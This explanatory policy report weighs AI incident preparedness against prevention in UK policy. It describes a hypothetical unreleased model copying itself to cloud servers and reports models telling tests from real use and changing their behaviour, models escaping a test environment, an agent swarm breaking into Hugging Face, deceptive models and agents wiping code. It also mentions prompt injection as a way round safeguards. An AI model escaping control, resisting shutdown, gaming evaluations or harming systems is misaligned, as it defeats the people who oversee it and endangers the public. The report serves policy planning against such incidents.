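# Preparing for AI incidents: the case for response capacity alongside prevention, and its place in UK policy

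## What do prevention and preparedness mean in AI risk policy?

AI risk policy consists of the laws, company commitments and government plans that aim to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. Most of it concerns prevention, meaning measures that lower the chance of a harmful event, such as testing a model before release, building safeguards into it, protecting it from theft, or restricting who may develop or use it. Preparedness means the plans, legal powers, trained people and exercises that a government or company puts in place beforehand so that it can respond effectively to harmful events that happen anyway. Policy writers call the risk that remains after preventive measures "residual risk", and preparedness is one of the main ways of dealing with it. Both prevention and preparedness could apply to any AI system, but the policy debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable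 general-purpose models at a given time.

### The emergency-management cycle

The terms "prevention" and "preparedness" come from emergency management, the profession that deals with floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Emergency managers usually split their work into four phases: prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. They draw the phases as a circle because whatever goes wrong in one emergency should change the preparations for the next.

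The UK government gives departments working definitions of prevention, preparation, response and recovery in *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023). Prevention, which it pairs with "mitigation", means stopping a risk from occurring or making it less severe. Preparation means writing response and recovery plans and testing them, for example through regular exercises. Response covers the decisions and actions that deal with an emergency's immediate effects, and recovery can include long-term work such as rebuilding infrastructure. The government's crisis manual, *The Amber Book* (2025), expands these to eight stages. The additions include checking that the preparations would work and learning lessons afterwards.

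Most familiar AI measures have an obvious place in this cycle. Pre-release testing is prevention because evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. A frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy tying dangerous capability levels to required safeguards, is also prevention. Exercises are purely preparedness. Officials act out an invented crisis to find gaps in the plan while those gaps do little harm.

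Incident reporting is harder to classify because it spans preparedness, response and prevention. Before anything happens, a legislature has to prepare by creating the duty to report and deciding who receives the reports. A report then sets off the response, and past reports help developers prevent a repeat. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, list California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, among the laws that impose such duties. They add that each law assumes the recipient can act on the reports. Emergency powers, meaning legal authority to compel information or action quickly during a crisis, also span more than one phase, because a parliament grants them in advance and ministers use them in the response.

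The word "preparedness" does not always have this meaning. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a frontier safety framework that is mostly about prevention. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI's stated policy is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. The framework is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking an ability is that the harm would be immediate or irremediable. This partly explains the emphasis on prevention, since a response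 can do little against such harm.

A few parts of the framework go beyond prevention. OpenAI counts monitoring as a safeguard if it catches malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of damage, and it promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework.

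Researchers can use the term just as loosely. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US federal government, counts efforts to prevent emergencies as part of preparedness. Its recommendations include regular drills, a hotline with expert staff, formal plans and a clearer division of duties between agencies, but also protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, which is prevention.

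### Incidents, near misses, emergencies and slow harms

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or creates a serious risk of it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The two overlap, and organisations draw the line between them in different places.

In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to actual harm. Its list of harms covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event with only the potential for harm an "AI hazard", and the gravest of these "serious AI hazards". The British technology trade association techUK summarises the latter as events that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

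British crisis officials use the broader sense of "incident". *The Amber Book* defines an incident as any event that is, or could lead to, a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. If a model escapes its test environment and engineers shut it down before it does any harm, the event is an incident under this definition but a hazard under the OECD's. The broader sense is more useful for preparedness because officials would want to act before harm occurs.

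An emergency is a matter of scale. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines it as an event or situation that causes or may cause serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to national security. A situation can therefore meet the definition before anyone has suffered, and under government guidance, the government's crisis system should respond even then. *The Amber Book* treats "emergency" and "crisis" as the same thing.

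Emergencies also differ in speed. Officials describe a crisis that arrives with little or no notice, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, as "rapid onset", and one that gives days, weeks or months of warning, such as an infectious disease spreading abroad, as "rising tide". Both kinds have an acute phase, in which people must make urgent decisions under uncertainty to regain control. A slow-building harm has no acute phase that anyone can date. Loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside the oversight of the people responsible for it, can be sudden or gradual. A model might escape its developer within hours. Or companies and public bodies might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody can check them.

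Preparedness work mostly concerns the acute cases, and part of the reason is that its tools fit them. A duty officer, a rehearsed plan and a power to compel action within hours are worth a great deal on the day of a cyberattack and very little against a decade of creeping reliance. *The Amber Book* leaves problems that persist after the acute phase largely to policy changes and the ordinary work of departments. The other part of the reason is convenience. Mengesha and colleagues say that they preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms because it is easier to say when such a crisis begins and where a government could step in. That is a fair way to choose planning scenarios, but it is no evidence that slow harms are smaller. (The UK's own risk register, they note, treats AI as a chronic driver of risk and not as an acute one.)

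### Preparedness and resilience

"Resilience" often appears beside "preparedness" in policy papers, but it is a wider idea. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt to advanced AI. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They contrast it with "capability-modifying" measures, which change what developers build or who gets access to it. The distinction follows climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

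Their scheme follows a chain of five steps: development of a capability, its diffusion to users, a harmful use, an initial harm, and the wider impact. Capability-modifying measures act on development and diffusion. Adaptation acts on the other three steps, by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the impact. The table maps their measures for one worked example, an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, onto the four-phase cycle.

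| Step in the chain | Type of measure | Example | Phase of the emergency cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and diffusion | Capability-modifying | Training a model to refuse harmful requests; releasing it in stages | Prevention |
| Use | Avoidance | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Prevention |
| Initial harm | Defence | AI tools that find and patch weaknesses; networks for sharing information | Prevention, and response once an attack is under way |
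| Impact | Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the power grid | Preparedness, response and recovery |

The two schemes divide the subject differently. An emergency manager would count much of adaptation as prevention, since a prosecution treaty or a patched weakness lowers the chance of a successful attack. Preparedness is the smaller part of adaptation that consists of getting ready to respond, such as drills for restarting a power grid. A hospital generator is better described as resilience, because it supplies power whether or not anybody has a plan. Bernardi and colleagues are also concerned with slow harms that preparedness tends to leave out, such as lasting disruption to the labour market, which they expect to be harder to deal with once it has caused wider instability.

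Not everyone uses "resilience" in this way. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge other standard meanings. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) adopts a definition closer to endurance, the ability of social groups to cope with external stresses and disturbances, but acknowledges that the term is controversial. British officials use "resilience" as a label for the whole emergency cycle.

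### One incident through the cycle

Several UK bodies would be involved in almost any serious AI incident. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, designates the lead department for each type of emergency. It coordinates the central response to an acute crisis through COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leads the response to major cyber incidents. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models.

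Mengesha and colleagues consider a case in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto servers rented from a cloud company. They point out that, even without knowing how likely this is, we can ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, who should have a say and what legal power could be used to stop it.

Prevention falls mainly to the developer, which can secure its own systems and test whether a model can replicate itself and resist shutdown. Published frameworks do not always address this ability directly. OpenAI's 2025 framework places it in a "research category" for further study, which does not by itself trigger the full set of safeguards.

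Detection would probably start with the developer as well, since few people outside the company might know that the model exists. The cloud company would see an ordinary customer with a growing bill. The NCSC might hear of it only if the copy broke into somebody else's systems, and AISI only if the developer reported it or AISI was already testing the model. An employee could be the first to report it, if there was somebody to tell. Wasil and colleagues describe a loss-of-control scenario in which worried staff at an AI company do not know whom to contact in government, a gap their hotline is meant to fill.

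It is less clear who would lead the response to a runaway copy of a model. In the UK, local emergency services and councils handle most emergencies, a lead department steps in when they need national support, and COBR coordinates when a crisis needs the whole of government. Local services would have little to do about a runaway copy. The government's 2023 list assigns lead departments by the service disrupted: the Treasury for financial services, the energy department for electricity, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for telecommunications. A copy that has not yet disrupted anything falls under none of these sectors. DSIT, which includes AISI, seems the natural candidate. Where the lead is unclear, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which department to choose and coordinates the response until there is a decision.

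For catastrophic risks, the government has kept the lead-department model but expects the Cabinet Office to provide leadership in the response, according to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. This does not establish who should plan beforehand, and Mengesha and colleagues found no one named as responsible for working out, across departments, what the government must be able to do in an AI crisis.

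The lead department would have to consult many organisations quickly. The developer knows the model, and the cloud company knows which machines it is renting out and to whom. AISI could advise on what the model is capable of and the NCSC on which systems were at risk. If the servers were in another country, the department would have to consult that country's government too. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own responsibilities for services such as health, so they would need to know if those services were under threat. Assembling this list during the incident would waste hours, so Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and to check their standing contacts with AI companies and regulators.

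Stopping the copy is a form of containment, which means keeping an incident from spreading. The quickest route might need no legal power, because a cloud company that agrees there is a problem can usually suspend a customer under its own terms. Legal power matters if the company refuses, or wants an order before it acts. Mengesha and colleagues have in mind powers to access cloud providers and to require a shutdown. The broadest existing instrument is the Civil Contingencies Act, under which the government can make temporary emergency regulations. The appendices to *The Amber Book* assign the drafting to the lead department, while the Cabinet Office coordinates the rest of government through Cabinet or COBR. Without a lead department, it is not obvious who would draft the regulations. Ministers would also have to argue that a model that had so far harmed nobody threatened serious damage.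 Unless terrorists or a hostile state at war were involved, they would probably have to base that argument on human welfare rather than national security.

Recovery would begin once officials were satisfied that no copy of the model was still running. It would include restoring any systems the model had damaged and fixing whatever had let it out, and the government would depend heavily on the developer for that fix. A different department can take the lead at this stage. On the 2023 list, the environment department leads the response to a flood in England, and the department then responsible for housing and communities leads the recovery. For the copied model, the choice of department to lead recovery would depend on what, if anything, the model had damaged.

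## Why do analysts argue that prevention is not enough?

A government has to deal with a runaway copy of a model only after the developer's own safeguards have failed. Analysts who call for more preparedness expect some such failures whatever developers do. Few of them want less prevention, but they think governments and companies have planned too little for what follows a failure. They point to the limits of testing, the weakness of voluntary promises, the spread of models beyond any one country's control, and the neglect and low cost of response planning. These arguments have different premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

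### Tests miss dangers and safeguards fail

The most common argument is that prevention always leaves some risk, because tests can miss what a model can do and safeguards can fail once people use it. The main review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts wrote with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.

CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports experts' finding that evaluations before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world. Some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If a model behaves well only when tested, we learn little from a good result. Safeguards are improving, but users can still get round them, for instance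 through prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads), according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

According to CADE's summary, the experts conclude that layered safeguards will have to be combined with stronger institutions and better detection tools. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that they make no specific policy recommendations. The review is therefore good support for the premise that prevention will not stop every incident, but it does not settle how much effort governments should put into response.

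Developers have run into the same problem. Anthropic (2026), the US company that makes the Claude models, wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose a low risk of helping someone build a weapon. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company says it has applied the stricter safeguards anyway in unclear cases like this one.

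*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain everything in a complex system. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If 100 people independently try to get round a safeguard and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the safeguard stops 99.99% of attempts, the chance is about 1%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers copy each other, but the example shows that "99% reliable" means little unless we know how many attempts there will be and how much harm one success would do.

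Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, uses Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* to give a more general reason to expect failures. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw, as when one fault starts a fire and another silences the alarm. In a tightly coupled system, processes run so fast, and with so little slack, that operators cannot isolate a fault before it spreads. Companies are now putting AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) into systems that already have both features, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" even when people take steps to prevent them.

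His evidence is weaker than his theory. He cites news reports of agents leaking sensitive information and wiping a company's code, but accepts that the costs so far have been fairly modest and have mostly fallen on whoever caused the incident. He also cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. This finding weakens his argument, because if most companies lack mature controls, many of these accidents are probably preventable and not "normal" in Perrow's sense.

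### Promises that depend on competitors

Much of the prevention at the frontier is voluntary, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic did this in February 2026.

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

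Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not contain that unconditional pledge. The company now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has added commitments to stay in line with them where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

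The gap between what Anthropic thinks all developers should do and what it plans to do itself is easiest to see for models that could help a team with expert backing make new kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a model should have a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get round its safeguards or steal it. For its own models, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. It is therefore advising governments to prepare for harm that it cannot promise to prevent.

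Anthropic's main explanation for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found that its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than expected, and that it could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cites a RAND judgement that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

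*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard every AI company's safety commitments as worthless. The harsher view goes too far, because Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards against biological misuse, publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit those reports to outside reviewers. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May. However, a government can no longer assume that Anthropic will stop if its safeguards fall behind.

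Fragile promises are a reason for governments to spend more on response only if binding rules will arrive late or demand too little. Otherwise governments could strengthen prevention, and Anthropic itself concludes that third parties should judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. Anthropic also gives some reason to expect delay when it complains that the US government has moved slowly on AI safety. The laws it mentions in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which is less than an obligation to pause.

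### Models beyond a government's reach

Even a binding law applies only where a government has authority. Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Misuse of these open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and heise online reports that their safety features are easier to remove. A developer can cut off customers who use a model through its own service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

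A government has a similar problem with developers in other countries. The UK can test a foreign company's model if the company agrees, but it cannot forbid a release in California. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says one reason to prepare is that powerful models may spread within a few years, and Bernardi and colleagues' case for adaptation starts from a similar expectation. Jackson adds that countries outside the race to build advanced AI can still suffer from other countries' accidents. In his worst scenario, a country that uses little AI is harmed by incidents elsewhere and gets no benefits to offset the harm.

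Wasil and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In two of their three main scenarios, a model's weights get out, either because a foreign state steals them or because the developer deliberately publishes them. In both cases they recommend that the government focus mostly on prevention, because nobody can "unrelease" a model. To prevent theft, they suggest security requirements and perhaps a highly secure national laboratory for the most dangerous work. For publication, they suggest the government could prohibit releasing some models or require the developer to show first that the national security risk is acceptably low.

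Both conclusions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends mainly on who has authority over the developer. A government that can stop the weights from getting out should concentrate on that, since it will have few options afterwards. A government without that authority has to prepare for the consequences. It cannot contain a model that is already on thousands of computers, but it can protect likely targets, catch people who misuse the model and treat the victims, so this argument supports resilience at least as much as emergency planning. Some of these defences may be weaker than they look. In the publication scenario, for example, the model helps users to order materials for pathogens that existing screening would not recognise.

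### Response planning as a neglected area

Mengesha's main argument is that the later stages of managing AI risk are neglected. Risk builds up as a model moves from its developer to the companies that deploy it and on to the institutions that rely on it, but most effort goes into the early stages, through testing, usage rules and audits. Later work, such as coordinating different sectors and managing a crisis, is mostly improvised. Mengesha's preprint and paper in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI are versions of one work, so they are not independent support for this argument.

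Mengesha thinks this will persist because of incentives. Companies gain from moving quickly and keeping their options open, while a published trigger for action restricts what their managers can do. The benefits of crisis readiness are spread across society, but the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for idle capacity, so each actor would prefer somebody else to pay.

Mengesha concedes that prevention "continues to dominate expected-value calculations for existential risk", but argues that, if some failures are inevitable, additional effort may achieve more in response than in prevention. Both can be true, just as a town may owe most of its fire safety to its building rules and still gain more from buying its first fire engine than from adding another rule.

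But the paper does not estimate what extra effort would achieve in prevention or response. Mengesha also thinks that societies probably underinvest in AI safety as a whole and that more prevention would still bring returns. A problem may be neglected because it is difficult. Neglect is a good reason to look for cheap improvements in response, but it cannot show that extra money should go to response rather than prevention.

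It is also debatable whether incident response is still neglected. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities published in July, includes a section on it, and Mengesha cites recent work on emergencies and loss of control. The narrower claim that companies and governments do not know how the others would act in a crisis is easier to defend. According to Mengesha, company frameworks have no explicit trigger or response for a runaway copy of an AI model that fails to improve itself any further, and the people who would have to deal with it might be discussing it for the first time.

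Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing resources, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they did not intend to carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for real readiness. The minimum version, with willing participants and regular exercises, seems worth trying because it costs little. The bonds would be much harder to introduce, since companies already resist commitments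 that limit their discretion.

### Does preparedness slow innovation?

Wasil and colleagues are the most optimistic that preparing need not be burdensome. They argue that a government can prepare without knowing exactly how likely each threat is, and can borrow methods it already uses against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. One of their models is a White House office created after Covid-19. They add that governments can invest in preparedness "without affecting innovation" while the debate about regulation continues.

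There is experience to draw on. Mengesha lists some of it, including the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report certain health threats within a set time, and the international scale that lets officials everywhere describe a nuclear accident in the same terms. These systems fit AI imperfectly, because AI incidents have less obvious boundaries than a reactor accident or an outbreak, and officials may have less time to act. The older systems also improved over decades of practice, which is a slow way to learn if the first serious AI incident is a very bad one.

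*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also presents preparedness as an alternative to heavy regulation. It proposes three capacities for the US government: awareness of what new AI systems can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response. Whether innovation would suffer depends on the proposal, so the table sets some of the proposals beside what they would require of companies.

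| Proposal | Made by | What it would require of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Formal plans and government drills | Wasil and colleagues | Little or nothing |
| Regular exercises with industry, and reviews after incidents | CNAS | Staff time |
| Regular interviews with staff at leading developers | Wasil and colleagues | Staff time and the disclosure of confidential information |
| Government auditors inside companies | Wasil and colleagues | Access to meetings and security-relevant information |
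| Compulsory information sharing and testing, if voluntary arrangements fail | CNAS | Disclosure, and possibly delay |
| Ways of running infrastructure without AI | Jackson | The cost of maintaining a second system |
| Confining the most capable models to a data centre with no outside connection | Wasil and colleagues | A different way of developing models, and probably far fewer customers |

The claim that innovation would be unaffected is plausible for drills and plans, but wrong for a rule that keeps a model off the internet. The effect of auditors and compulsory testing would be somewhere in between, depending on how long the audits and tests took.

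Governments cannot rely on low-cost measures alone, because their plans depend on information that companies hold. Without warning from companies, officials will respond late even if their plans are excellent. Wasil and colleagues noted that, under the 2024 US rules, developers did not have to report dangerous capabilities they discovered outside formal safety tests. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more costly to companies, so it wants officials to plan now for a compulsory system.

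CNAS and Jackson go further than Wasil and colleagues and argue, for different reasons, that preparedness would help a country's AI industry. CNAS worries about public backlash, noting that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades. It expects a practised response to stop individual setbacks from causing panic. Its researchers have since called OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment a "warning shot". The nuclear comparison shows that accidents can badly damage an industry, but not that a better response would have saved nuclear power. It is also an equally good argument for preventing accidents.

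Jackson argues on economic grounds that a country should care about the net benefit of AI, after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. In his hypothetical example, one country gets advanced AI first, and another gets it later but has 5% lower costs from AI incidents. The second country eventually overtakes the first.

How long a follower takes to overtake the leader depends heavily on how costly the incidents are. Suppose both countries gain benefits *b* a year, the leader pays costs *c* a year, and the follower starts *T* years later and pays 0.95*c* a year. After *t* years the leader has accumulated (*b* − *c*)*t* and the follower (*b* − 0.95*c*)(*t* − *T*). The follower is ahead once *t* is greater than *T*(*b* − 0.95*c*)/(0.05*c*). If incidents consume 90% of the benefits, a follower that starts two years late is ahead after about six and a half years. If they consume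 10%, it needs about 360 years. Jackson says that resilience matters more as the risks get worse, but the modest costs he has observed so far are closer to the second case.

There is also some tension between Jackson's and Mengesha's arguments. If resilience gives a company an advantage over its competitors, companies have a reason to pay for it, and it should not stay neglected for long. Jackson partly answers this by noting that a careful company can still be harmed by a careless one it is connected to, so it may decide that protection is not worth buying. The likely result is that companies will pay for their own backups and limits on their own agents, while a government will need to organise shared arrangements, such as knowing whom to call at another company.

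### What remains if prevention works well

A government could make incidents rare among the developers under its authority without weakening the argument from the spread of models, because the danger would come from outside. Only prevention that covered every capable developer, including those that publish their models' weights, would weaken that argument.

The argument from fragile promises depends on prevention being weak, and would largely disappear if governments turned the promises into enforceable rules. Jackson's economic argument would also weaken, since fewer incidents would mean smaller savings. CNAS's argument depends less on the number of incidents, because one bad accident could be enough to cause a backlash.

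Better prevention would reduce the risk of AI incidents but not eliminate it. If prevention halved the number of incidents, it would also halve the expected benefit of response capacity, other things being equal. That capacity would still be worth having for rare incidents that could do great harm, where a quick response could limit the damage. Some of it would be useful even if no AI incident ever happened. Jackson gives the example of biosecurity, where measures against an AI-assisted attack would also help against natural disease.

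The incentive problem that Mengesha describes could get worse after several quiet years, when companies and ministers find it harder to justify idle capacity. Responders would also get less practice. A country with very few AI incidents would have to learn almost everything from exercises and other countries' failures.

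## Why do others put prevention first, and how should effort be divided?

Preparedness is worth funding only if a response can still change the outcome after prevention has failed. People who put prevention first doubt that it can in the worst cases, because some harms are irreversible and others may be over before officials have met. They also worry that companies may take more risks if they expect a government to deal with the consequences, and that crisis exercises take experts' time away from testing models.

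People who want more prevention disagree about how far it should go. Some would ban the most dangerous systems, and others would slow development until safeguards catch up.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

Miotti makes the bleakest version of the argument in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. His non-profit, ControlAI, campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, by which he means swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He thinks such systems could overpower governments and might cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to carry out a recovery plan.

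Some people who build frontier models share this fear. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with their users' interests, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. This is his personal judgement, but even a much lower figure would be alarming.

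ControlAI has written the same idea into a bill for the UK Parliament. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. These organisations would have to respond to an incident, so their response to such a system would fail more or less by definition. This helps explain why ControlAI wants to stop anyone from building one.

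Preparedness would be useless if AI systems went straight from harmless to unstoppable, but intermediate cases have already occurred. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Responders can deal with an incident of this size, and what they learn may help prevent a worse one. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced ControlAI's bill, has warned that we "may not get many more" early warning shots, which would make it more important to investigate the ones we get.

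Many irreversible harms also vary in severity. Nobody can bring back the victims of an epidemic, but a public health team that stops it after 100 deaths has achieved a great deal if it would otherwise have killed a million people. Planners therefore need to know whether a response can stop the harm from growing. Irreversibility rules out a useful response only if the harm reaches its full size at once, or if nobody is left who can act.

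### Events that outrun officials

During an incident, software can act faster than a committee can meet. AI abilities may also improve faster than governments can write plans and laws, so officials could be preparing for outdated systems.

Amodei is mainly worried about the pace of improvement. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors. He thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun our ability to understand and control the results. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned AI swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a worry, not a forecast, and gives no probability. His earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared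 political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Mengesha draws the opposite lesson, that if AI incidents leave governments too little time to learn by practice, they have to build response capacity beforehand. For example, a cloud company that has already agreed what evidence would make it suspend a customer can act on a runaway copy of a model as soon as that evidence arrives, without waiting for anyone to decide who is in charge.

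Prior agreement cannot help much if an attack is over in minutes. Only automatic defences would be fast enough, and Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. Companies would need to install them well before an attack, so these defences are closer to resilience than to emergency planning.

Slow institutions are a problem for prevention too. Amodei concedes that passing laws takes time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But voluntary standards are easy to abandon, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge.

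The speed argument is therefore a better case for buying time than against preparedness. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement by AI company staff who want industry and governments to have the "option to buy time". They add that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

### Should governments slow AI development or ban superintelligence?

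Amodei now thinks that slowing down would be useful, but he says it made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time about controlling powerful ones. Today's models can act as agents and sometimes deceive people, so he thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from them. If companies spent even an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

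His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step, which is useful for preparedness as well as prevention because the evaluators would report incidents as well as check whether a company kept its safety promises.

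In November, Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if it no longer believed this.

Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The table compares the draft that ControlAI published before the bill reached Parliament with Amodei's proposals.

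| | Amodei's proposals | ControlAI's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Slow the frontier so that safeguards can keep up | Prevent anyone from building superintelligence |
| Using AI to improve AI | A wait of 60–90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successors | A crime to set out to automate AI research, with a sentence of up to life imprisonment |
| Power to stop a developer | Authorities could block training or deployment if capabilities passed set limits without matching safeguards | The Home Secretary could suspend work and issue emergency directions |
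| Other countries | Coordination among democracies, talks with authoritarian states, and export controls on China | A duty on ministers to seek a worldwide ban |
| Plans for failure | Evaluators inside companies who report incidents | Government preparedness plans, with an exercise at least every six months |

ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, whether intentionally or recklessly. Because a ban on the finished system might come too late, the draft also restricts its "precursors", including computing power and skills such as hacking or manipulating people without meaningful human direction. Deliberately making a material improvement in one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. This might cover some defensive work, such as a security firm training an autonomous agent to break into its clients' systems to find their weaknesses.

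The territorial limits of ControlAI's draft matter even more. It would not apply to work done wholly outside the UK, where the companies that most worry Amodei and Miotti do most of their work. A British ban would therefore achieve little without the international agreement. The draft allows for this by requiring the Home Secretary to prepare for a superintelligence developed abroad, with plans for coordinating the armed forces, police and intelligence services, keeping the government and critical infrastructure running, and informing the public.

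ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* also supports amending another bill to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI, the leading British campaign for a ban, therefore wants both prevention and preparedness, but puts prevention first because it expects preparedness to fail against the worst systems.

The bill is unlikely to become law. Private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without government sponsorship, rarely do, because Parliament gives them little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November 2026.

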